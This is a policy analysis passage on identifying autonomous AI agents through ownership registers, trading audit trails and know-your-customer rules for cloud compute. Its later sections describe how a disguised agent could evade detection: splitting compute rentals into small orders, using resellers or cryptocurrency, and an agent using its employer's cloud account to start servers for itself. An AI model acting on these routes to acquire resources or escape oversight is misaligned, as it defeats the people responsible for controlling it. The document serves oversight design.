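Know-your-agent checks depend on know-your-customer checks. If a service verifies only those who admit to being agents, it burdens honest agents and gives disguised ones another reason to hide what they are. Verifying everybody means that an agent without a principal needs a real person to let it use their identity, and investigators can question that person. But it also burdens millions of human sellers, and a marketplace may not want to do that to catch a few disguised agents that nobody has complained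 about.

### Companies with an AI in charge

A seller can also be a company, in which case the marketplace or bank has to identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Beneficial ownership rules are meant to expose people who hide behind companies, and they differ widely between the United States and the European Union.

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to make most small companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, and they need not name owners who are US persons. A separate rule, in force since 2018, requires banks to ask most company customers to name anyone who owns at least 25% of the business and one person who controls it. The bank may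 therefore be the only institution that asks an American company who owns it.

EU countries keep registers of beneficial owners. A company must generally record anyone who owns more than 25% of it or controls it in some other way. If it cannot identify such a person, it records its senior managers. The EU's highest court ended unrestricted public access to the registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, but they remain open to authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. A new regulation will apply common rules across the EU from 10 July 2027 and lower the ownership threshold from more than 25% to 25% or more.

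Both systems define a beneficial owner as a human being and have no way to record that an AI agent makes a company's decisions. If an agent ran a translation company with one inattentive shareholder, an EU register would correctly list the shareholder as the beneficial owner. If no shareholder met the threshold, the register would list a manager, who might do whatever the agent recommended.

An AI agent cannot formally head an ordinary company in many places. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires all of a corporation's directors to be natural persons, and the United Kingdom requires at least one director to be. Limited liability companies are more flexible in some US states. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that their internal agreements could give a software system lasting control of a company that has no human members, though other scholars dispute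 this.

An agent would not need any of that to control a company in practice. Luna already makes many of the decisions at Andon Market, though the owners watch it closely. Less attentive owners could, without breaking any company law, let an agent decide what the company sold, whom it paid and how much computing it bought. They might even have authorised the agent's decisions, in the sense that they had told it to do whatever made money.

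A register would not reveal this, but a bank that phoned the owner might notice that the owner could not explain the company's customers or server bills.

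## Labelling and auditing automated trades on exchanges

An AI agent that traded shares or cryptocurrency would need only an account and some money, not customers, and its orders would arrive among millions of others placed by software. Stock exchanges have dealt with automated orders for decades, and regulators in Europe, India and the United States have detailed rules for recording where orders come from and who is responsible for them.

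### What the European label covers

The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), usually called MiFID II, requires a regulated market to be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one, and who initiated each order. The market's member firms supply this information by flagging their orders, and regulators can request it.

According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any part of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a human approves the order before it goes out. Software that only suggests an investment does not count, as long as a person decides the details of the order. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

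Because machines routinely help to place professional traders' orders, the label alone rules out very little. Investigators learn more from the other two pieces of information: which algorithm was used and whose it was.

### One order from the algorithm to the regulator

Suppose an investment firm in Paris manages a pension fund's money, and one of its algorithms decides to buy 500 shares in a carmaker.

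A firm must have set methods for testing a trading algorithm before using it, and a designated person must authorise its use. The British text of this rule is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. The UK kept many of the EU's trading rules when it left. The firm also gives the algorithm a code. Under the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the code must belong to only one set of software or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reuse it for another.

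When an algorithm decides to buy, its identifying code goes into the field for whoever made the investment decision. If another algorithm then chooses the exchange and when to trade, its code goes into a separate field, which the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* describes.

The exchange keeps both codes. It also records the member firm that submitted the order, any broker that passed it along, and the client, as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires. After the trade, the firm reports it to its national regulator. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires the report to identify companies by a registered code and human clients by full name and date of birth.

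| Step | What the record contains | Who is named |
|---|---|---|
| The firm approves the algorithm | Test results and approval, in the firm's own files | The person who authorised it |
| The algorithm decides to buy | The algorithm's code | Nobody |
| Another algorithm chooses where and when | That algorithm's code | Nobody |
| The exchange accepts the order | Both codes, the firm and the client | The firm and the client |
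| The firm reports the trade | The same details, in a standard format | The firm and the client |

A regulator who questioned the purchase would find two codes that don't identify a person, along with the name of the firm that has to explain them. According to ESMA's briefing, a firm that uses a supplier's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to switch it off without the supplier's consent. An exchange member that lets a client send orders directly to the exchange must ensure that the client follows the rules. MiFID II also requires the exchange to be able to stop that client's orders without stopping the member's own.

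### Where the European label stops

An investment firm must give an algorithm a code only when the firm makes the decision, either for itself or for a client who has authorized it to decide. If a customer's AI agent logs in to the customer's brokerage account and buys 500 shares, the broker does not have to identify the agent, and the record shows an ordinary purchase by the customer.

This hides the agent but names its owner, whom an investigator could ask about the trade.

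The labels also depend on firms describing their own software correctly. ESMA worries that firms may report too few algorithms without a shared definition. Some might count many instruments and markets as one strategy, while others might claim to run thousands.

An agent built on a language model would make this harder. The same program might follow price trends in the morning and bet against them in the afternoon without any change to its code. ESMA expects each strategy to be testable and distinguishable. It suggests testing again after a firm retrains a machine-learning component or replaces an outside provider, and it warns that small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. It is hard to see how a firm could meet these expectations with an agent that rewrites its own strategy every day, and a cautious compliance officer would probably refuse to connect it.

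### India's identifier for retail orders

India has tried to cover customers' own algorithms as well. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Indian securities regulator SEBI, requires algorithmic orders from retail investors to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. Brokers must secure the connections that carry these orders, and exchanges set the criteria for approving companies that supply algorithms.

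The circular distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic is disclosed, from "black box" ones, whose logic is not. Providers of black-box algorithms must meet extra requirements, including registering as a research analyst. An agent based on a language model would presumably count as a black box, because nobody can write out its rules in full.

Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they send orders faster than a set rate. This limit is a sensible way to protect an exchange from a flood of orders, but an agent making five trades a day would stay well below it. An investigator could then learn little from the identifier about what had made the decision, and would have to rely on the broker's knowledge of its customer.

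SEBI planned to start in August 2025 but moved the date to October after brokers and software suppliers asked for more time to prepare. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) extended the timetable again.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The main American system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), tracks orders rather than algorithms. For decades, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sent brokers questionnaires about their trades on blue paper, then switched to an electronic version in the late 1980s. Separate audit trails for shares and options followed, but combining them was slow and prone to error. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives this history and describes the CAT, which the exchanges reported as fully implemented in July 2024.

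Suppose the order for 500 shares goes to an American broker instead. The broker sends 300 to one exchange and 200 to another, then cancels the second part and sends those 200 elsewhere. Each broker and exchange reports what it did, using its own identifier for the order. The CAT links these identifiers in a "daisy chain" and gives the sequence a single number, so a regulator can follow the order from start to finish.

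A customer code does the same for people, letting regulators see one customer's trades across several brokers even if each broker knows only about the trades it handled. The companies that hired North Korean remote workers had no such code to connect their records.

The CAT no longer contains customers' names. The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and names and addresses of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer details they already held. A regulator that wants a name must now ask the broker. The European record includes the client's identity from the beginning.

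For AI agents, this is a useful example of how to link accounts without exposing everyone's identity. It works because a broker is responsible for each customer code and must reveal the customer's name when the regulator asks.

A separate rule requires large traders to identify themselves to the SEC. It applies to anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month. An agent with a few thousand dollars would be far below those thresholds.

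### What the records have caught

The idea for the CAT grew out of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, recalled in *Statement On CAT Funding* that regulators lacked ready access to consolidated order data when the crash happened. He said CAT data had since helped SEC staff report on the 2021 surge in GameStop shares and analyse insider trading.

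CNA reports that the SEC also cited the data in the prosecution of an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. Front-running means trading ahead of someone else's large order to profit from the price change it will cause. To prove it, an investigator has to compare the timing of different people's orders, which is hard to do from one broker's files.

European authorities told ESMA that they use transaction reports extensively to detect market abuse and monitor risks. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) credits that work with making EU markets safer. These are good reasons to keep the records, but they come from the agencies that use them, and a few successful cases can't show what share of manipulation goes undetected.

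The cases also concern trades that harmed someone or disrupted a market. An agent that bought shares on Monday and sold them at a profit on Thursday would do neither. Surveillance software screens for patterns such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and then cancels them. A modest profit does not match these patterns, whether a person or an AI agent earned it.

### What the records cost

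In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, though cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. One reason for the higher cost is that the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the original plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. At the 2024 volume, the 2026 budget works out to about a ten-thousandth of a cent per event. Recording each sale by an AI agent need not be expensive either, once somebody has built a system to do it.

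Getting thousands of firms to report in the same way costs much more. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* puts the annual operating cost of the EU's three overlapping reporting regimes at between €1 billion and €4.2 billion. Firms often report the same trade several times in different formats and must change their systems whenever one set of rules changes. ESMA wants to replace this with a single report, which could start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest.

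Britain is also trimming its requirements. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the fields in a report from 65 to 52, and the FCA expects the full package of changes to save firms more than £100 million a year. ESMA has listed several optional fields that supervisors should stop pressing firms about, including the option type and the short-selling indicator, but not the fields that identify algorithms.

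On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, and to fund it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that brokers would keep reporting much the same information and that the existing rules remain in force in the meantime. The transition would probably not be complete until late 2027, according to Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*. Some conservatives had wanted to abolish the system because of its cost and its collection of personal data.

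### Venues with weaker identification

An agent could avoid stockbrokers by trading on a decentralised exchange, a set of blockchain programs that lets people swap cryptocurrency directly from their wallets. Many of these exchanges don't require traders to open an account or give a name.

Automated traders are common on decentralised exchanges. Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib (2024), in *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance*, studied traders who profit from price differences between these exchanges and other markets. They estimated that this activity made up more than a quarter of the volume on Ethereum's five largest decentralised exchanges between September 2022 and October 2023. That estimate excludes other kinds of automated trading, so the total automated share was probably higher. Eleven traders accounted for over 80% of the $132 billion in arbitrage volume.

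Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, vary more. Some verify their customers as a broker would, while others have let people trade from a cryptocurrency wallet. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo and colleagues, 2025) estimated that traders on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, made about $40 million in a year from inconsistent prices. Such prices rarely last long, so software is well suited to exploiting them, but the estimate does not separate bots from human traders.

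Anyone can see the trades on these venues but not who made them, as with x402 payments. This is almost the opposite of a stock exchange's weakness.

The EU has extended part of its labelling system to cryptocurrency. *Identification of person or computer algorithm within the crypto-asset service provider* (2025) requires a company that makes investment decisions for itself or its clients to record the person or algorithm responsible. Regulators can question the company, but the rule does not help when an agent trades from its own wallet through a program that no company operates.

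### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, is the best-known test of whether language models can make money this way. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange. The models received the same market data and traded without human help for about two and a half weeks.

| Model | Return |
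|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together, the six models turned $60,000 into about $43,000. Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill. If all six had been equally good and luck alone had spread their results just as widely around the average loss of 28%, the best would typically have gained about 16%, not far from Qwen's 22%. If a coin flip had decided whether each model made a profit, two or more would have done so 89% of the time.

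Nof1 held another round later that autumn, using US shares. A then-unreleased version of Grok was the only model to finish with an overall profit. One winner in a short contest is again too little evidence to distinguish skill from luck. A test that could do so would need many more runs, over months that include both rising and falling markets.

These models are also more than a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer basic mistakes. But trading profits depend on outperforming other traders, who can use the new models too.

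### Capital, competition and market depth

An agent can start working as a translator with almost no money, but its profit from trading depends on how much it has to invest. An agent with running costs of $168 a week needs $8,736 a year. With $10,000, it would have to earn 87% a year to cover those costs. At a more realistic 10%, it would need about $87,000. At that rate, the $50,000 that Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would earn enough to cover about 30 weeks of costs a year.

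The blog-writing agent might save $416 in 13 weeks. At a 10% annual return, that would earn about $42 a year, enough to run the agent for less than two days.

The derivatives in Alpha Arena allowed the models to borrow, which lets a trader take a larger position with a small sum but also makes ruin more likely. An agent that borrows enough to hold a position worth five times its own money loses all of that money if the price falls 20%. Unlike a human trader, who can go back to a salary, an agent without a sponsor could then no longer pay for its server.

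Competition removes the easiest profits. In short-term trading, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, and both pay fees. The eleven traders who dominated arbitrage on Ethereum presumably had fast systems and plenty of capital. A newcomer renting an ordinary server would mostly find opportunities that these traders had missed or did not want.

Those opportunities are often small because of limited market depth, the amount traders can buy or sell before the price moves. Suppose a prediction market sells a "yes" share for 48 cents and a "no" share for 49 cents, and the correct one will pay $1. Buying both costs 97 cents and guarantees a profit of 3 cents before fees. If only 200 pairs are available at those prices, even a rich buyer can make only $6 from them.

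Lack of capital therefore limits a small agent, and market depth limits a large one. A large agent would also be easier to notice, since other traders study big wallets and regulators study big accounts. A skilful agent could still turn a few thousand dollars into a living, but trading looks like a poor way for an agent with no money to get started. It would be more useful to an agent that already had access to somebody else's account.

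### Order labels for agents that sell services

A similar label for services would be easy to design. Every sale could carry a code for the agent that made it and the name of whoever is responsible for that agent. But a share order has to pass through a member firm to reach the exchange, while an agent can sell a translation by email, so no single company or regulator sees all such sales.

Freelance marketplaces could still require labels on their own sites, and payment companies could require them for the accounts they provide. The most useful exchange rule to copy would be the one that makes members responsible for the clients they give direct access to the exchange. A marketplace or payment company that was similarly responsible for the agents it let in would have a strong reason to find out who was behind them. It would also need a way to suspend one agent without closing all of the same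 customer's accounts.

Linking records across these companies would be harder. The CAT took 12 years to become fully operational after the SEC's rule, even though every broker was already licensed and used to answering the regulator's questions. Freelance work has far more small sellers and no common format for describing a job. A shared system would also face the same privacy objections as agent IDs and the CAT.

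A narrower system could begin with the agent's income. Marketplaces and payment companies would give each verified owner one code that they all use, and record which accounts paid into which others, without storing the content of each job. These records could show that 40 apparently unrelated sellers sent their earnings to the same account, and the company holding that account could then ask its owner why. The system would not detect an agent paid entirely in cryptocurrency by private customers.

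## Customer checks for rented computing power

An AI agent that earns only cryptocurrency from private customers could avoid marketplaces and banks, but it would still have to spend the money. Money is useful to an AI agent largely because it buys compute. A company that rents out compute can refuse a customer or switch off the rented servers, so the purchase is a natural place to check customers.

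Most proposals for customer checks are meant to stop foreign hackers and militaries from using American chips. The newest US rule, from November 2026, covers only very large rentals, but a self-funding agent might need only one server.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to check their largest AI customers, much as banks check theirs. The requirement would apply once the total number of calculations in a customer's project reached a threshold. The paper suggests initially setting this threshold at the level of GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have met it at the time.

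A cloud company could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's data, because it already bills by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into a number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers when they reach 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

The checks would cover the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, its intended use of the compute, and anyone it sublets to. The provider would report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include links to a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

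A footnote in the proposal discusses an AI model that acts like a computer worm and seeks more compute, perhaps to copy itself. It recommends verifying that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. A disguised agent would find this check the hardest to pass, but the $50 million threshold would exempt an agent that rents only a little compute. At $4.50 per chip-hour, $50 million buys about 11 million chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for some 158 years. The proposal also doesn't cover compute for running models, which an agent needs from day to day.

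Egan and Heim mention combining their scheme with a light check on every cloud customer. The light check would provide most of the combination's protection against disguised acquisition.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The US Commerce Department proposed a similar light check in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have covered every American company that rents out servers, with no minimum amount of compute and no exception for free trials.

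Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, IP address, and means and source of payment. They would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or went out of use, and tell the department each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

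Separately, a provider that knew a foreign customer might be training a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks would have had to report the customer and the training run. The department left the technical threshold to later rules.

| | Egan and Heim | Commerce Department proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be identified | Customers with projects near or above the threshold | All customers, but providers verify only foreign ones |
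| Threshold | About the compute behind GPT-4 | None for identity checks, undecided for training reports |
| What the government hears about | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Foreign training runs for certain large models |

The identity checks could have made it harder for a foreign-based agent with no principal to rent computing power, because the proposal recognises only people and legal entities as customers. American customers would have given their details, but providers would not have had to verify them, since the order behind the proposal concerned foreign hackers.

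The proposal seems never to have been finalized or become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports in January 2025, but the identity checks rested on a separate 2021 order that he had signed. In June 2026, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill suggests that these companies had no broad duty to report.

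### The rules in late 2026

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that renting out computing power did not count as an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled chips. The Senate had not passed the bill by November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

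The department went ahead anyway with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

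Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it is a warning sign if a data centre cannot or will not answer. Unless the supplier resolves it, the rule presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Data centres may also have to find out about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Those that already serve the restricted companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

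The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal authority for all of it, because the department had supported the bill that would grant that authority.

These duties concern the nationality of the companies that use the chips and apply only above the threshold. They were not designed to find a small customer with no principal, and neither was the May 2025 guidance summarised by Kharon, a risk research company. That guidance warns that cloud services for Chinese AI models may need a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. US sanctions law also forbids cloud companies from serving people on the Treasury's sanctions list, but an agent with an invented name would not be on it.

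The European Union does not appear to have a general duty to verify who rents a server. Its AI Act mostly regulates the companies that develop, sell and use AI systems. A developer must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ calculations, but the Act does not require the company renting out the chips to check who the developer is. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Those figures could help authorities find undeclared data centres, but they would not reveal unusual customers at data centres that comply.

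### What compute costs at different scales

IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour for one H100. Nebius, an AI cloud company, raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

At Nebius's price of $4.50 an hour per H100, a standard server with eight H100s costs $6,048 a week. Nebius's revenue averaged about $44.8 million a week in the second quarter of 2026 ($582.3 million in total), so a customer renting one such server would account for about 0.01% of it.

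| Chips | Cost per week | Cost per year | Share of Nebius's weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $6,048 | $314,000 | 0.01% |
| 750 (the US threshold) | $567,000 | $29.5 million | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | $756,000 | $39.3 million | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | $75.6 million | $3.9 billion | 169% |

An eight-chip server is an ordinary purchase for a small software firm or a university laboratory. It would take about 7,400 customers of that size to produce Nebius's revenue, too many for its staff to know individually.

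Renting a thousand chips, however, costs $756,000 a week at list prices, and Nebius could have at most about 59 customers paying that much or more. Large customers usually get discounts, so the real limit is probably higher, but a sales team could still know every one of them by name. For a single provider, a buyer therefore becomes one of a few customers of its size somewhere in the hundreds of chips.

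A customer renting 100,000 chips from Nebius would have to pay more than Nebius's entire revenue. Only leading AI companies and a few other very large companies spend on that scale, so an unknown buyer would be noticed. Elon Musk said that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had secured $40 billion in debt for chips and data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. That sum would rent 100,000 H100s for about ten years.

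Scarcity gives providers another reason to look closely at large orders. Asianet Newsable reports that rental prices rose 35% for H100s and 160% for the newer H200s during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks one kind of H100 contract as sold out from February to April. A provider with more applicants than chips can more easily turn away a customer who won't identify themselves, though it may instead prefer whoever pays most.

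The agents in the earlier examples are far too small for these checks to matter. The blog-writing agent, with an estimated surplus of $32 a week, would have to save for 189 weeks to rent an eight-chip server for one week. It would more likely pay another company to run the model and rent only an ordinary server for its files and programs. At Nebius's prices, a server with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory costs about $22 a week. No rule about AI chips would apply to that server, although the 2024 proposal would have covered it. The company that runs the model could also cut the agent off, so it needs to know its customers too.

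### Training and running a model

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results. Developers therefore want one large cluster with fast connections. Egan and Heim point out that orders for such clusters usually involve advance requests and negotiations with a sales team, so the provider has met the customer before the work begins. They expect most customers to fall either far below or well above the threshold.

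Copies of a model can answer separate requests without exchanging anything, so a customer can run them on separately rented chips. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 chips to run copies of a model that fits on eight. Chips rented in 125 orders of eight would do about the same work, at the same list price, as chips rented in one order of 1,000. The single order would make the customer one of Nebius's largest, but each small order would look like one from a university laboratory.

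Some bank customers split their cash deposits to avoid the reports that American banks must file on amounts above $10,000, and the practice eventually became a crime. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to split their rented computing power in a similar way. Splitting would be awkward for training models but much less so for running them, which Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover.

Many small rentals also create many chances of discovery. If each of 125 accounts has an independent 1% chance of attracting a provider's attention in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 72%. But the customer would lose less than 1% of its compute if that account were closed, unless the provider could find the other 124.

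Providers would have to compare records to find customers who spread their rentals across several companies. Egan and Heim note that US competition law may restrict this, though regulators have said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. It could show that one bank account was paying for servers at six providers, but it would not help detect a customer who rents from only one.

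### Can anyone police the purchase of compute?

AI safety researchers have debated this in a forum discussion of autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto machines outside its developer's control. One participant thinks it would be hard to stop such a system from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute. The participant also thinks that as these agents grow and do more work, they become easier to detect and shut down.

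Others doubt that anyone could fully control the rental of single eight-chip servers. A great many untracked chips are already in use around the world, and one participant had rented three such servers the previous week without any identity check.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The main sceptic accepts that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of its chips, and does not expect them to rival a well-funded company. The sceptic claims only that eliminating every one of them would be difficult, while the other side is mostly concerned with whether such agents could grow. Both could be right, and the price table suggests that they are. Checks on a thousand-chip customer are practical, and the November rule already relies on data centres being able to carry them out, but its threshold is 94 times the size of the server that worries the sceptics.

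The cost also depends on the size of the model. One participant estimated that a very large future model might need eight to twelve of these servers just to hold it. At Nebius's price, that would cost between $48,000 and $73,000 a week, far more than any agent in the earning tests has made. An agent running a smaller model could rent less computing power, but would probably also be worse at earning money.

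The argument that payments are easy to stop is weaker for disguised acquisition than for crime, because there is no victim to complain and no stolen money for a bank to trace. The cloud company would have to rely on its own check of the customer.

### Resellers, foreign providers and cryptocurrency

A reseller rents computing power in bulk and rents it out to others. The original provider sees one large, reliable customer and may know nothing about the people using the computing power. The 2024 proposal would have given American resellers the same duties as other providers and required providers to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days of evidence that it was not checking its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security was unsure how many companies this would affect and gave a range of about 25 to 1,812.

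Foreign providers are harder for any one government to reach. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. A customer renting eight chips from the same operator would not have prompted such a purchase and would have been much less likely to attract press attention.

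The United States has some influence abroad because its companies supply most of the best chips. Nvidia has said it will stop selling to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, NDTV Profit reports. But strict American checks could send customers to countries with looser ones. Egan and Heim therefore recommend an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering.

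Some providers accept cryptocurrency, so customers can pay without a bank having checked their identity. The 2024 proposal would have made providers record the source of each payment, including the customer's wallet. An investigator could then use the public ledger to connect an agent's x402 earnings with its server bills, but could name the customer only if somebody had verified their identity.

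### Privacy and the cost of checking everyone

A check that could catch an agent renting one server would have to cover every customer who rents one. CDT, a civil liberties group, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that cloud companies would have to demand documents from Americans just to establish that they were American. The companies would also have to keep details of foreign customers' payments and logins for long periods. CDT argued that the reports on AI training would force companies to hand over customer information that US law forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or similar order.

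Egan and Heim's scheme avoids most of these objections by using billing records and exempting small customers. But a disguised agent would be among those small customers, so a government could cover it only by lowering the threshold, which would sacrifice the privacy that the exemption protects.

Checking everyone would also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. Cloud companies would presumably spend far less, because they have fewer customers and already collect email addresses and payment details. Enforcement takes money as well. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply.

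A reasonable compromise would be for providers to verify the legal person behind every account that can rent AI chips, and to ask more detailed questions about owners and purpose only of customers who rent hundreds of chips. This would let a student with a small website stay anonymous, but also an agent that rents a $22 server and pays another company to run its model, unless that company checked its customers too.

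### An agent on a legitimate company's account

None of these checks would stop an agent that buys compute through its employer's account, because the company is real, its owners are on file and it pays its bills. An agent with permission to start servers could add one for its own purposes, and the cloud company would see a customer in good standing buying slightly more. An agent inside an AI developer could similarly misuse the developer's own chips.

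Another eight-chip server adds only 0.8% to the bill of a company that already rents a thousand chips. A small firm that has never rented an AI chip would be more likely to notice a $6,048 charge, as long as someone reads the invoice.

The cloud company can help because it records which login started each server. It could require a person's approval before an agent's login rents anything new, or send a weekly list of new servers to a manager whose email the agent does not handle. The manager would have to know what each server was for, or be willing to switch off any that nobody could explain.
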